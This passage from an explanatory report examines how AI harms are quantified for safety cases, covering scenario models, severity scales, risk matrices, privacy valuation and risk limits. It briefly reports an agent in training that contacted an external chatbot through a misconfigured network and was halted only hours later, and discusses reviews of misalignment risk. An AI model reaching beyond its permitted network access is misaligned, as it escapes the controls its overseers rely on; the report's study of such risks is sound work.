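But the uplift model assumes that harm comes from an attacker who wants to cause it and has to work to do so, and that safeguards reduce harm by making this work take longer. This fits some privacy breaches, such as when an intruder spends weeks trying to get a clinic's AI assistant to reveal patient records. It does not fit a patient who asks an honest question and gets a false answer, because she isn't trying to get around any safeguards and making that harder would not deter her. It also does not fit an agent that deletes the wrong folder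 by mistake. For these harms, the developer would need a different model, based on how often the system errs and how often someone catches the error.

The month of reaction time is also too long for harms that happen quickly. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as taking more than two weeks, which gives the developer some time to respond to a failing safeguard before the harm happens. But an agent can email a file to the wrong person in a second, and the recipient may have had the file for weeks by the time a monthly forecast shows the problem.

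### Building a figure from a scenario

Clymer and colleagues leave the choice of T to the developer, along with many of the estimates. Murray and colleagues set out in more detail where such estimates could come from. Their model is aviation, where US rules allow failures that prevent safe flight and landing less than once in a billion flight hours. That is one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Airlines have records of a vast number of flights, whereas AI developers have few records of harm, so Murray and colleagues rely on scenarios and expert judgement. They propose six steps:

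1. Choose scenarios that together represent a large part of the risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage if all the steps succeed.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable signs that a model would help attackers, such as its score on a benchmark.
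5. Ask experts how much a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The experts give a range and a most likely value for each factor. They follow a structured procedure that researchers also use in environmental risk assessment and political science. Few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models for additional estimates, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts.

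Here is how the last step might go, again with invented figures, for criminals who lock small firms' files and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 0.5% to 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $100,000 to $2.5 million |

The middle estimates multiply to $2 million a year. Multiplying all the low ends gives $25,000 and all the high ends $160 million, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each of the four factors from its range, multiplying them, and repeating this thousands of times. If the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), 90% of the results fall between about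 $190,000 and $21 million. If skilled groups both succeed more often and do more damage, the factors are not independent, and the true range is wider.

The average result is about $5.5 million, far above the middle estimate, because a few very bad years raise it. The scenario would breach a limit of $5 million on expected damage, even though most years would stay well below it. The simulation also gives about a 13% chance of more than $10 million in damage in a year. If experts expect a new model to raise the chance of success from 2% to 3%, with the same relative uncertainty, average damage rises by half, to about $8.2 million, and the additional $2.7 million is due to the model.

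Murray and colleagues value such figures partly because they can turn out to be wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction of a "significant" increase in cybercrime, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, its makers know they have to revise it.

Critics of numerical safety cases point out that a chain of claims is less certain than any single claim in it. With ten independent claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The usual way of combining claims also assumes they are independent, which they rarely are. Murray and colleagues concede that the difficulty partly applies to their own approach, but reply that they can still make top-level claims with high confidence because they estimate quantities as ranges and carry the uncertainty through the simulation.

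The reply is partly right. A statement such as "between $190,000 and $21 million" can deserve high confidence because the range is so wide. But the simulation includes only the uncertainty that people put into it. If the experts all share a mistaken belief about attackers, or if the most damaging scenario was left off the list, the computed range will be too narrow, and running the simulation more times will not reveal the error.

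Murray and colleagues acknowledge that few records exist of harm that investigators can directly link to AI, which makes it hard to check the models against reality. They mention biological weapons as one exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how frequent they can be. They have tested the method most extensively on cyber offence, where the harm is economic and measured in dollars. They also intend it to work for harmful manipulation, but they don't claim that it covers diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

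Most of the method also works for privacy breaches. Experts can estimate how many people try to steal records, how often they try and how likely they are to succeed. The damage per success is harder to estimate. Counting leaked records again gives only a limit on exposure, so an analyst who wants to measure suffering first needs a severity scale.

SaferAI also rated the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, with scores from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies lacked, among other things, a quantitative risk tolerance, a figure for how much risk a company will accept. Without one, a developer could carry out all six steps and have nothing to compare the result with. This gap is easier to close than the lack of data, since a company can choose a tolerance before it knows how to measure the risk. But choosing one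 would publicly commit the company to accepting some number of deaths or injuries, which may explain some of the reluctance.

### What developers and their reviewers conclude

OpenAI moved towards safety cases over the autumn of 2026. In September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. Its early guidelines for this documentation cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation.

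By November, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's description of how it works. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

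The clearest number in that summary is 35 seconds, the longest a central control system takes to stop a research model's output after someone orders a halt. This applies whether or not the researchers built a stop function into their own programs, and an outsider with access could check it by timing a halt. The time limit reduces exposure to a running agent, but the harm possible in 35 seconds still depends on what the agent can reach.

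The new limit also starts counting late. On 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a badly configured network service. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. The new limit would have shortened only the very last part of that delay, and it could not have kept the question from getting out.

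Anthropic's *Risk Report* received two outside reviews from METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers the argument that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

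Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Buhl and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an inability argument, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This problem is more basic, because an assessment that would rate the risk as low either way is little evidence that it is low.

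METR had much more information for its second review because Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Even with the extra data, it could not determine whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it thought this plausible.

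## Severity scales and the problem of a common unit

A clinic that knows how often its AI assistant leaks a medical record still has to decide how bad a leak is, compared with a wrong dose of medicine or a loss of $10,000. Risk analysts usually make such comparisons with a severity scale, which sorts harms into a few levels from trivial to catastrophic. The scales published for AI since 2025 are precise about deaths and dollars but much vaguer about privacy and rights, and they barely cover deception.

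### How to build a severity scale

Building a severity scale means choosing the kinds of harm and the number of levels, then writing an anchor for each combination. An anchor is a threshold or description, such as "20 or more deaths", that an assessor can compare with a real case.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from nuclear power and spaceflight. An assessor traces how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, then rates the severity and likelihood of that harm in broad bands, because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. The severity scale has six levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic".

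Wisakanto and colleagues first define the levels in deaths, by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), beginning with 21. Level 2 starts at 21 deaths, level 3 at 21 × 34 = 714, and level 4 at 714 × 55 = 39,270, which they round to 20, 700 and 40,000. They deliberately widen the gaps to reflect how harm from AI could cascade through society. They then translate the deaths into "isolevels", the amounts of other harms that belong on the same level. The last column below is a simple division.

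| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | People out of work for a year, at least | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 300 | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | $10 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most of humanity cannot earn a living | $0.8 million |

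On the first three levels, one death equals $10 million, or about 300 people out of work. The $40 billion on level 4 should probably be $400 billion, since an example of that level elsewhere in the paper involves losses of $500 billion. The 15,000 on level 5 must also be a mistake. The dollar value per death is low on level 6 because losses can't exceed all the wealth in the world, and 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to $5 quadrillion, several times that amount.

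The framework's severity scale has no row for privacy or rights, although the framework lists privacy among the areas where harm can occur, and one of its examples ends with an agent forwarding sensitive data to an outsider. To rate that leak, an assessor would have to express it in deaths, dollars or one of the other rows. If the charity's agent leaked all 500 records it can open, each record would have to count as a $20,000 loss for the leak to reach the lowest level of damage.

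*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) does include privacy and rights. It reports a survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. The scale has anchors for ten kinds of harm, and four of them show the difference in precision.

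| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most "limited restrictions (minor inconveniences)" | At most a "contained breach of basic data" |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | "Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands of people" | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
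| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | "Major to widespread rights violations affecting thousands of people" | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to "near-total rights suppression" | From a breach affecting over 1 million people to "societal-level privacy collapse" |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Up to a "global human rights catastrophe" | "Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy" |

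Two assessors who know the facts will agree on whether a loss exceeded $1 million, but they could easily disagree about whether a restriction on the rights of 5,000 people was "severe" (level 2) or "major" (level 3). The privacy entries leave less room for disagreement because they are based on the number of people affected, but they scarcely distinguish between kinds of data. A leak of 900 shopping lists and a leak of 900 psychiatric files are both level 2. Above a million people, the entries describe a kind of society instead of giving a number.

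Deception has no column of its own. Misinformation appears under malicious content and democratic norms, so if a chatbot misled a patient about her insulin, an assessor would rate the harm by any physical injury that resulted. Only the environmental column mentions whether damage can be reversed. An agent that permanently deletes a family's photographs gets the same rating for property damage as one that deletes photographs that are backed up, unless the assessor puts a price on the difference.

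The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on a similar scale. The tracker began with ten kinds of harm and now has 13, having added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and "epistemic harm", the category closest to deception. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, in which the model first summarised the reports of an incident and listed the harms. The model then rated each harm in a second request, using only the list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

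Spot checks suggested that the tool's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, with disagreement more common for qualitative harms. On a five-level scale, two points can separate "minor" from "severe". The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article on this has not yet appeared. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, an overview of 1,600 incidents, says that a systematic validation study is still incomplete.

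Part of the difficulty is that some harms are hard to observe. The tracker and the Delphi study both use scales adapted from a framework by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023) separates tangible harm, which people can observe, from intangible harm, which has no material effect or cannot be observed directly. Data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible harm. A better-worded anchor would help two assessors agree on how to rate a leak they both know about, but would not help them find one that nobody has noticed.

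### Two harms on one level

The top level of the Delphi scale starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss, and the financial range extends to $10 trillion and beyond. Dividing $100 billion and $10 trillion by a million deaths gives $100,000 and $10 million per death.

Official values tend to be higher. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. This figure adds up what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and is not the price of any particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, a financial loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,300 deaths. On the Delphi scale, the loss is catastrophic, but 7,300 deaths are one level lower, at "severe".

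The implied price of a death also changes from level to level. The top of level 3 is 99 deaths or $100 million, which implies about $1 million per death. The top of level 4 is a million deaths or $10 billion, which implies $10,000 per death. For privacy breaches, the implied price falls from $1,000 per person at the top of level 2, where a breach affecting 1,000 people ranks equally with a $1 million loss, to $100 at the top of level 3.

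Saeri and colleagues did not set these prices deliberately. They tested the scale on six experts and raised the catastrophic threshold for financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. This left a $50 billion loss without a level. They acknowledge that the anchors on a level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of one million. They say fixing this would take a separate Delphi study of the scale.

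One can use such a scale without accepting that harms at the same level are equally bad. Mylius asserts no equivalence between levels across categories, so a 4 for privacy means only that a breach was worse than one rated 3 for privacy. In the Delphi study, each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk, covering all ten kinds of harm, so the estimates do not separate the categories. On average, the experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Some may have been thinking of a million deaths, others of a $100 billion loss or of a society that can no longer tell what is true. These would be similar predictions only if the outcomes were about equally bad.

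The same applies to a developer who writes in a safety case that no incident will exceed level 3. On the Delphi scale, the developer is then treating 99 casualties, a $100 million loss and the exposure of a million people's data as equally acceptable. The developer can avoid this by setting a separate level for each kind of harm, as in a harm vector. The charity could say that no leak will exceed level 2 for privacy, because its agent can open only 500 records, and make a separate claim about physical harm. If a leaked address led someone to a donor who was in hiding, the claim about physical harm could fail while the privacy claim still held.

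### Why levels cannot be added or multiplied

The numbers on an ordinal scale record only the order of the levels, so levels 1 to 5 could just as well be labelled A to E or given any other numbers in the same order. An average of the levels, however, depends on which numbers the author chose.

Suppose risk A is certain to cause level 4 harm, while risk B has an equal chance of causing level 2 or level 5 harm.

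| Numbers given to levels 1 to 5 | Average for A | Average for B | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,005 | B |

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, but which risk comes out worse depends on the set used. For money, the second set is more accurate, because each threshold on the Delphi scale from $10,000 up is at least 100 times the one before.

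Saeri and colleagues nevertheless report average severity. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all average 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The percentages are more informative than the averages because they don't depend on an assumption about the distance between severity levels.

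Adding levels also fails. Adding the levels of two level 2 leaks gives 4, but their combined severity is always level 2 or level 3. Two leaks affecting 100 people each are still level 2 when combined. If they affect 600 people each, with no overlap, the total is 1,200 people, which is level 3.

The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) rejects numerical cost-benefit analysis for risks to human rights, but it calculates severity by adding a score for the gravity of the harm to a score for how many people it affects. A grave violation of a few people's rights can then get the same severity score as a milder violation of many people's. The choice of points therefore sets a trade-off between people without anyone having to defend it.

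Multiplication causes similar errors in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Many organisations multiply the two ratings and deal with the highest scores first. Suppose likelihood also has five levels, with 1% to 10% as level 3 and anything over 50% as level 5. An agent with a 60% chance of losing $2 million scores 5 × 3 = 15, and one with a 5% chance of losing $5 billion scores 3 × 4 = 12. The first gets priority, although the second's expected loss of $250 million is about 200 times the first's $1.2 million.

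In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks land in the same cell. It can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When more likely harms are also milder, a matrix can be what Cox calls "worse than useless", giving worse results than choosing at random.

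Even a two-by-two risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything over 0.5 counts as high. A harm with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has one high rating, so it is rated a medium risk. A harm with 0.375 for both has no high rating, so it is rated a low risk. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.065 for the medium risk and 0.141 for the low one. If every harm in a portfolio has a likelihood and severity that add up to 0.75, as these two do, every low risk is larger than every medium one.

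Cox's criticism applies to AI in particular because many AI harms follow this pattern. Chatbots often make small mistakes and rarely make disastrous ones. But the criticism doesn't rule out every use of levels. For example, a clinic could claim that at most one session in 10,000 leads to a privacy breach of level 3 or worse. To check this, an assessor only needs to decide whether each breach is at least level 3, then count those that are.

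### Ranking harms by their levels

Some statisticians have tried to rank kinds of harm directly from ordinal ratings. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that numerical scores are unreliable, citing evidence that curators of an incident database gave the same incident different severities and that annotators disagreed about whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive. They say a ranking is safer because it doesn't assume any particular distance between levels.

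To calculate their measure, AIH, an analyst orders the levels of each kind of harm and finds the share of incidents at or below each level. The analyst then plots those shares against the levels' ranks, and the AIH is the area under the curve. The more incidents sit at the upper levels, the larger the area.

In one set of annotated incidents, political and physical harms ranked highest, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need urgent attention. The order remained stable when they varied the number of annotations and when they added noise, so a few careless annotators are unlikely to have produced the result.

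AIH still depends on assumptions about the distance between levels. With six levels numbered 0 to 5, each level that an incident moves up adds one-sixth of that incident's share to the area. AIH would rise by 0.067 if 150 of 1,500 incidents moved from level 1 to level 5, and by the same amount if 600 moved from level 1 to level 2. It therefore ranks harms by their average level, with equal steps, and can mislead in the same way as the average in the example of risks A and B. Vei and colleagues say that AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity measure that uses average ranks.

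For each kind of harm, the MIT tracker gives an incident separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) sought a single measure that keeps the three ratings together. They used 1,498 incidents exported in June 2026.

Giudici and colleagues extend the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally people share income. They replace people with the five severity levels, and income with the number of incidents at each level, counted separately for each of the three types of rating. For every possible group of levels, they calculate its share of the levels and its share of the incidents under each type of rating. They plot each group as a point, and the smallest convex shape containing all the points is the Lorenz zonoid. It is larger when the incidents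 are spread less evenly across the levels. Two indices related to the Gini index of inequality summarise the unevenness.

The results almost reverse the AIH ranking.

| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Rank by AIH | Relative distance-Gini | Rank by distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 2 | 0.370 | 9 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 3 | 0.378 | 8 |
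| Financial | 0.306 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

Environmental harm ranks first on the distance-Gini because almost no incident caused any. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that only one incident has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Nearly all incidents therefore sit on one level, which is about as uneven as a distribution can be. Environmental harm scores 0.461, and the index would be 0.462 if every incident sat on one level for all three ratings. The score would be the same if that level were "catastrophic", because the formula compares every pair of levels and ignores their order.

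Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate more severe or more common harm. Yet they suggest that the categories with the highest values, including environmental and infrastructure harm, may deserve closer attention when people set priorities. Their figures don't support that suggestion, but they also don't show that AI's environmental harm is small, because the tracker's ratings cover single incidents and leave out harm that builds up gradually.

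The AIH ranking also depends heavily on which incidents reach a database. In the tracker, harm to democracy ranks sixth for direct harm and physical harm seventh, but political and physical harms ranked highest in *AI Harmonics*, which used a different database and different categories. Both databases contain reported incidents, so neither shows how many people used AI without being harmed. A developer could use such rankings to notice a neglected kind of harm, but could not derive a numerical ceiling from them.

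### Converting harms into money or years of health

With a common unit, an analyst could add up different harms and compare the total with a limit. Courts already convert some non-monetary harms into money. In January 2025, in *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 for the uncertainty about what would happen to his data. He had used "Sign in with Facebook" to register for an event through a European Commission website, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States.

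Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) mention the award in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* as evidence that courts can put a monetary value on the right to data protection. At €400 per person, the total would be €200,000 for the charity's 500 records and €400 million for a million people. On the Delphi scale, a financial loss of €400 million would be level 4, but a privacy breach affecting a million people is level 3.

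But Bindl had asked for exactly €400 for the transfer, so the court never had to decide whether the harm was worth more. An internet address is also not much like the home address of a woman in hiding. And a court sets an award for one dispute after the facts are known, whereas a developer has to choose a figure beforehand. An analyst could collect hundreds of awards and use a high one as a cautious estimate, but awards, like insurance claims, leave out people who never discover the harm.

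Economists often ask what people would pay to avoid a harm, which is how they estimate the value of a statistical life. For privacy, the answers are unstable. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap one for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Both groups faced the same choice, so the experiment gives no single price for privacy, even for gift card purchases.

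Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a developer who used it without adjustment would count a leak of rich people's data as worse than the same leak of poor people's data. For deception, how much someone would pay to avoid a false answer depends on what the answer is about and what they would have done with it, and people asked in advance don't know either of these things.

Health economists have a non-monetary unit, the health-adjusted life year. It counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction, based largely on surveys of how people rate different conditions. Suppose a chatbot misleads a patient about her insulin, and as a result she lives ten years with a complication that lowers her health to 0.8 and then dies two years early. She loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 years to illness and 2 to early death, or 4 in total. The unit treats rich and poor patients alike,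 and it accounts for permanence, at least in health, because a lasting injury counts in every remaining year.

Measuring harm in health-adjusted years would let a clinic compare a false statement about insulin with one about an antibiotic, and add up the injuries from both. The total could also include harm from a privacy leak that makes a patient depressed. But a victim who never discovers a leak loses no healthy years, and neither does someone whose health is unaffected by a chatbot's lie about politics. Health-adjusted years therefore capture only the health effects of deception and privacy breaches, and a limit on years lost would leave the other harms without a limit.

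### The arguments for and against a price

The best argument for putting a price on harm is that people's decisions imply a price even when they refuse to name one. Suppose a clinic could pay a reviewer $50,000 a year to prevent 25 leaks, and declines. If it understood the choice and had the money, it has treated preventing a leak as worth less than $2,000. Another department might be spending $10,000 for every leak it prevents. Moving some of that money to the reviewer would prevent more leaks at the same total cost, but the clinic is unlikely to notice this unless someone works out the two prices.

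This is a good reason to calculate the price a decision implies, but it doesn't show that the price is fair. The clinic's refusal shows what the clinic would pay, but the patients bear the harm, and nobody has asked the patients whether they would accept $2,000 to have their records leaked.

Gasiola and colleagues explain why it is hard to put a price on every kind of harm under European law. Money is a workable unit for the right to property or the freedom to conduct a business, but not for freedom of expression or for principles such as democracy and the rule of law. When the European Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act, it concluded that it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

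The EU AI Act allows some trade-offs. For example, it bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes. No amount of money overrides the ban, so an employer can't escape it by paying the employees or showing that the system is very profitable. Putting a single price on the harm would lose this distinction between money and other purposes, because it would permit the system whenever the profit was high enough.

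Philosophers raise a more general objection, that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Joseph Raz gives a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a patient can't say whether losing $5,000 or having her diagnosis leaked to her colleagues would be worse. If the two were equally bad, the leak would be clearly worse than losing $4,900. But she may find that choice just as hard. In that case neither option is worse and they aren't equally bad, so there is no exact exchange rate between them for her.

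An economist could reply that the patient hasn't thought hard enough and would eventually settle on a rate. Even if Raz is right, she can probably say that the leak is worse than losing $10 and less bad than losing everything she owns. That gives a range instead of a price. Nagaraj and Lee's claim that no exchange rate between harms is defensible would then hold for exact rates, but a cautious analyst could still use the top of the range. The range may be too wide to help, though. If it runs from $500 to $500,000 per patient, a limit on a leak of 500 records would be between $250,000 and $250 million.

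Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking interferences with rights on a coarse ordinal scale, without assigning them monetary values. They point out that courts rank rights whenever they decide that one outweighs another, and suggest that many such decisions could reveal how much weight courts give to each factor. But when a court protects someone's data against a company's commercial interest, it ranks the two interests on one set of facts without showing how far apart they are. Inferring weights would take many cases in which the stakes varied by known amounts, and real disputes rarely vary that way.

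They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever measurement method gives their system a low risk. Pricing the harm makes this easy. A developer who takes €400 per person from *Bindl* can report that the worst leak from the charity's agent would cost €200,000, and no one could call the figure invented. A reviewer is better protected if the safety case states the limit in the harm's own unit, here 500 people's records, and gives any price separately with its source, so that the reviewer can reject the price and still use the limit.

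## Combining severity and probability into a limit

A limit of 500 leaked records applies equally to an agent that leaks every week and one that leaks once in a century. A limit has to include probability as well as severity to distinguish between them. Safety-critical industries usually express acceptable risk as severity times likelihood, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). But there are other ways to combine the two, and a system that passes one kind of limit can fail another.

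### Four limits on one loss table

Suppose the charity can choose between four agents and knows exactly how each behaves. Each agent has at most one leak a month, always of the same size for that agent. The last row of the table gives the charity's limits, and figures in bold exceed them.

| Agent | Records per leak | Chance of a leak in a month | Expected harm | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) | Largest possible leak |
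|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | **5** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 6% | 3 | **50** | 50 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 4% | 3.6 | 0 | **72** | 90 |
| D | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | **500** |
| Limit | | | 4 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

Each agent fails one limit and passes the other three.

Expected harm is the average harm over all months, which here is the size of the leak times its probability. Agent A leaks 10 records in half of all months, so its expected harm is 5 records a month. Agent D has by far the lowest expected harm, although it leaks all 500 records in one month out of a thousand.

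Value at risk at 95% is the smallest number of records that the leak exceeds in no more than 5% of months. Agent B leaks 50 records in 6% of months, so its value at risk is 50. Agent C leaks in only 4% of months, so its value at risk is 0, and would still be 0 if it leaked 90,000 records each time.

Expected shortfall at 95% is the average over the worst 5% of months. For agent C, these are the 4% with a leak and another 1% without one, which gives (4 × 90 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 72. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses. It wanted the rules to capture "tail risk", the danger of rare but very large losses.

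Expected shortfall is still an average over the worst months, so it depends on what share of months the charity includes. Over the worst 10% of months, agent C's figure falls to 36, and the agent passes. Over the worst 0.1%, agent D's figure rises from 10 to 500. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a language model so that its operator can adjust this share after training. The paper calls choosing the share for a particular use "a nontrivial calibration problem" and does not solve it.

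A hard limit is one that no benefit or payment can justify exceeding. If the charity forbids any leak of more than 100 records, agent D is unacceptable no matter how rarely it leaks or how much work it saves. The charity could make agent D acceptable by restricting its account to 100 records, without estimating any probabilities.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive has used something close to a hard limit for chemical plants. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, sorts the risk to any individual into three bands. In the "intolerable" band, the operator must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle band, the operator must adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested maximum ratio of cost to benefit of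 10. An operator near the top of the middle band might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per expected death prevented. In the lowest band, following good practice is normally enough.

### Averages need more than a ranking

The charity can average its leaks because records are countable. For other harms, someone first has to turn each outcome into a number. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk of an AI system as its expected harm:

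R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability, L(ω) is the size of the harm, and Σ sums over all outcomes. The proposed software estimates risk continually while the AI system runs and tries to keep it within a budget. The budget has separate shares for datasets, hardware and models, but only the total has to stay within the limit, so a risky dataset can use the hardware's unused share.

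The formula has the same difficulty as the severity scales, because L has to combine the type of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and how fast the harm spreads. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that each field of use needs its own way of measuring harm and its own budget, but they don't provide either.

Even when deaths are the only harm, the product of severity and probability can be too uncertain to compare with a limit. Using broad bands like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, an assessor might estimate that an accident has a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 and would kill between 20 and 700 people. Expected deaths are then between 0.0002 and 0.07 a year. If the limit is 0.01, the assessor can't tell whether the system passes. A cautious assessor would use the top of the range and fail the system.

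In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied expected shortfall to social harm. They gave 901 prompts on sensitive subjects to 11 language models, all of them now old. Three language models scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, and a formula combined the scores into one. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45, but over the worst 5% of prompts Gemini averaged 3.50 and Claude 3.78. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose expected shortfall exceeds a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 3.6, Gemini would pass and Claude would fail, though a gap this small may be noise.

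The tolerance also has the same weakness as an average of severity levels, since Abhishek and colleagues describe their combined scores as "ordinally meaningful". They report results on a 0-to-1 scale and a logarithmic scale that stretches the upper end. Both scales rank answers in the same order, but over the worst 5% of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro is worse than Qwen3-235B on the 0-to-1 scale (0.971 against 0.967) and better on the logarithmic one (3.868 against 3.895). The gap is again tiny, but which model looks worse depends on the choice of scale, and the scores provide no basis for that choice.

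Expected harm and expected shortfall therefore need a scale on which the distances between levels are meaningful. Value at risk and hard limits need only a ranking, because they depend on how often harm passes a given level. This is awkward for harms that people can rank but not measure, since bank regulators moved away from value at risk. Setting several limits at once partly solves the problem, because it restricts the worst cases without averaging their severity. Alongside its limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions for privacy breaches of level 3 or worse, the clinic could allow breaches of level 4 or worse in at most 1 in a million sessions, and design the system so that level 5 is impossible.

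### Assessing severity first

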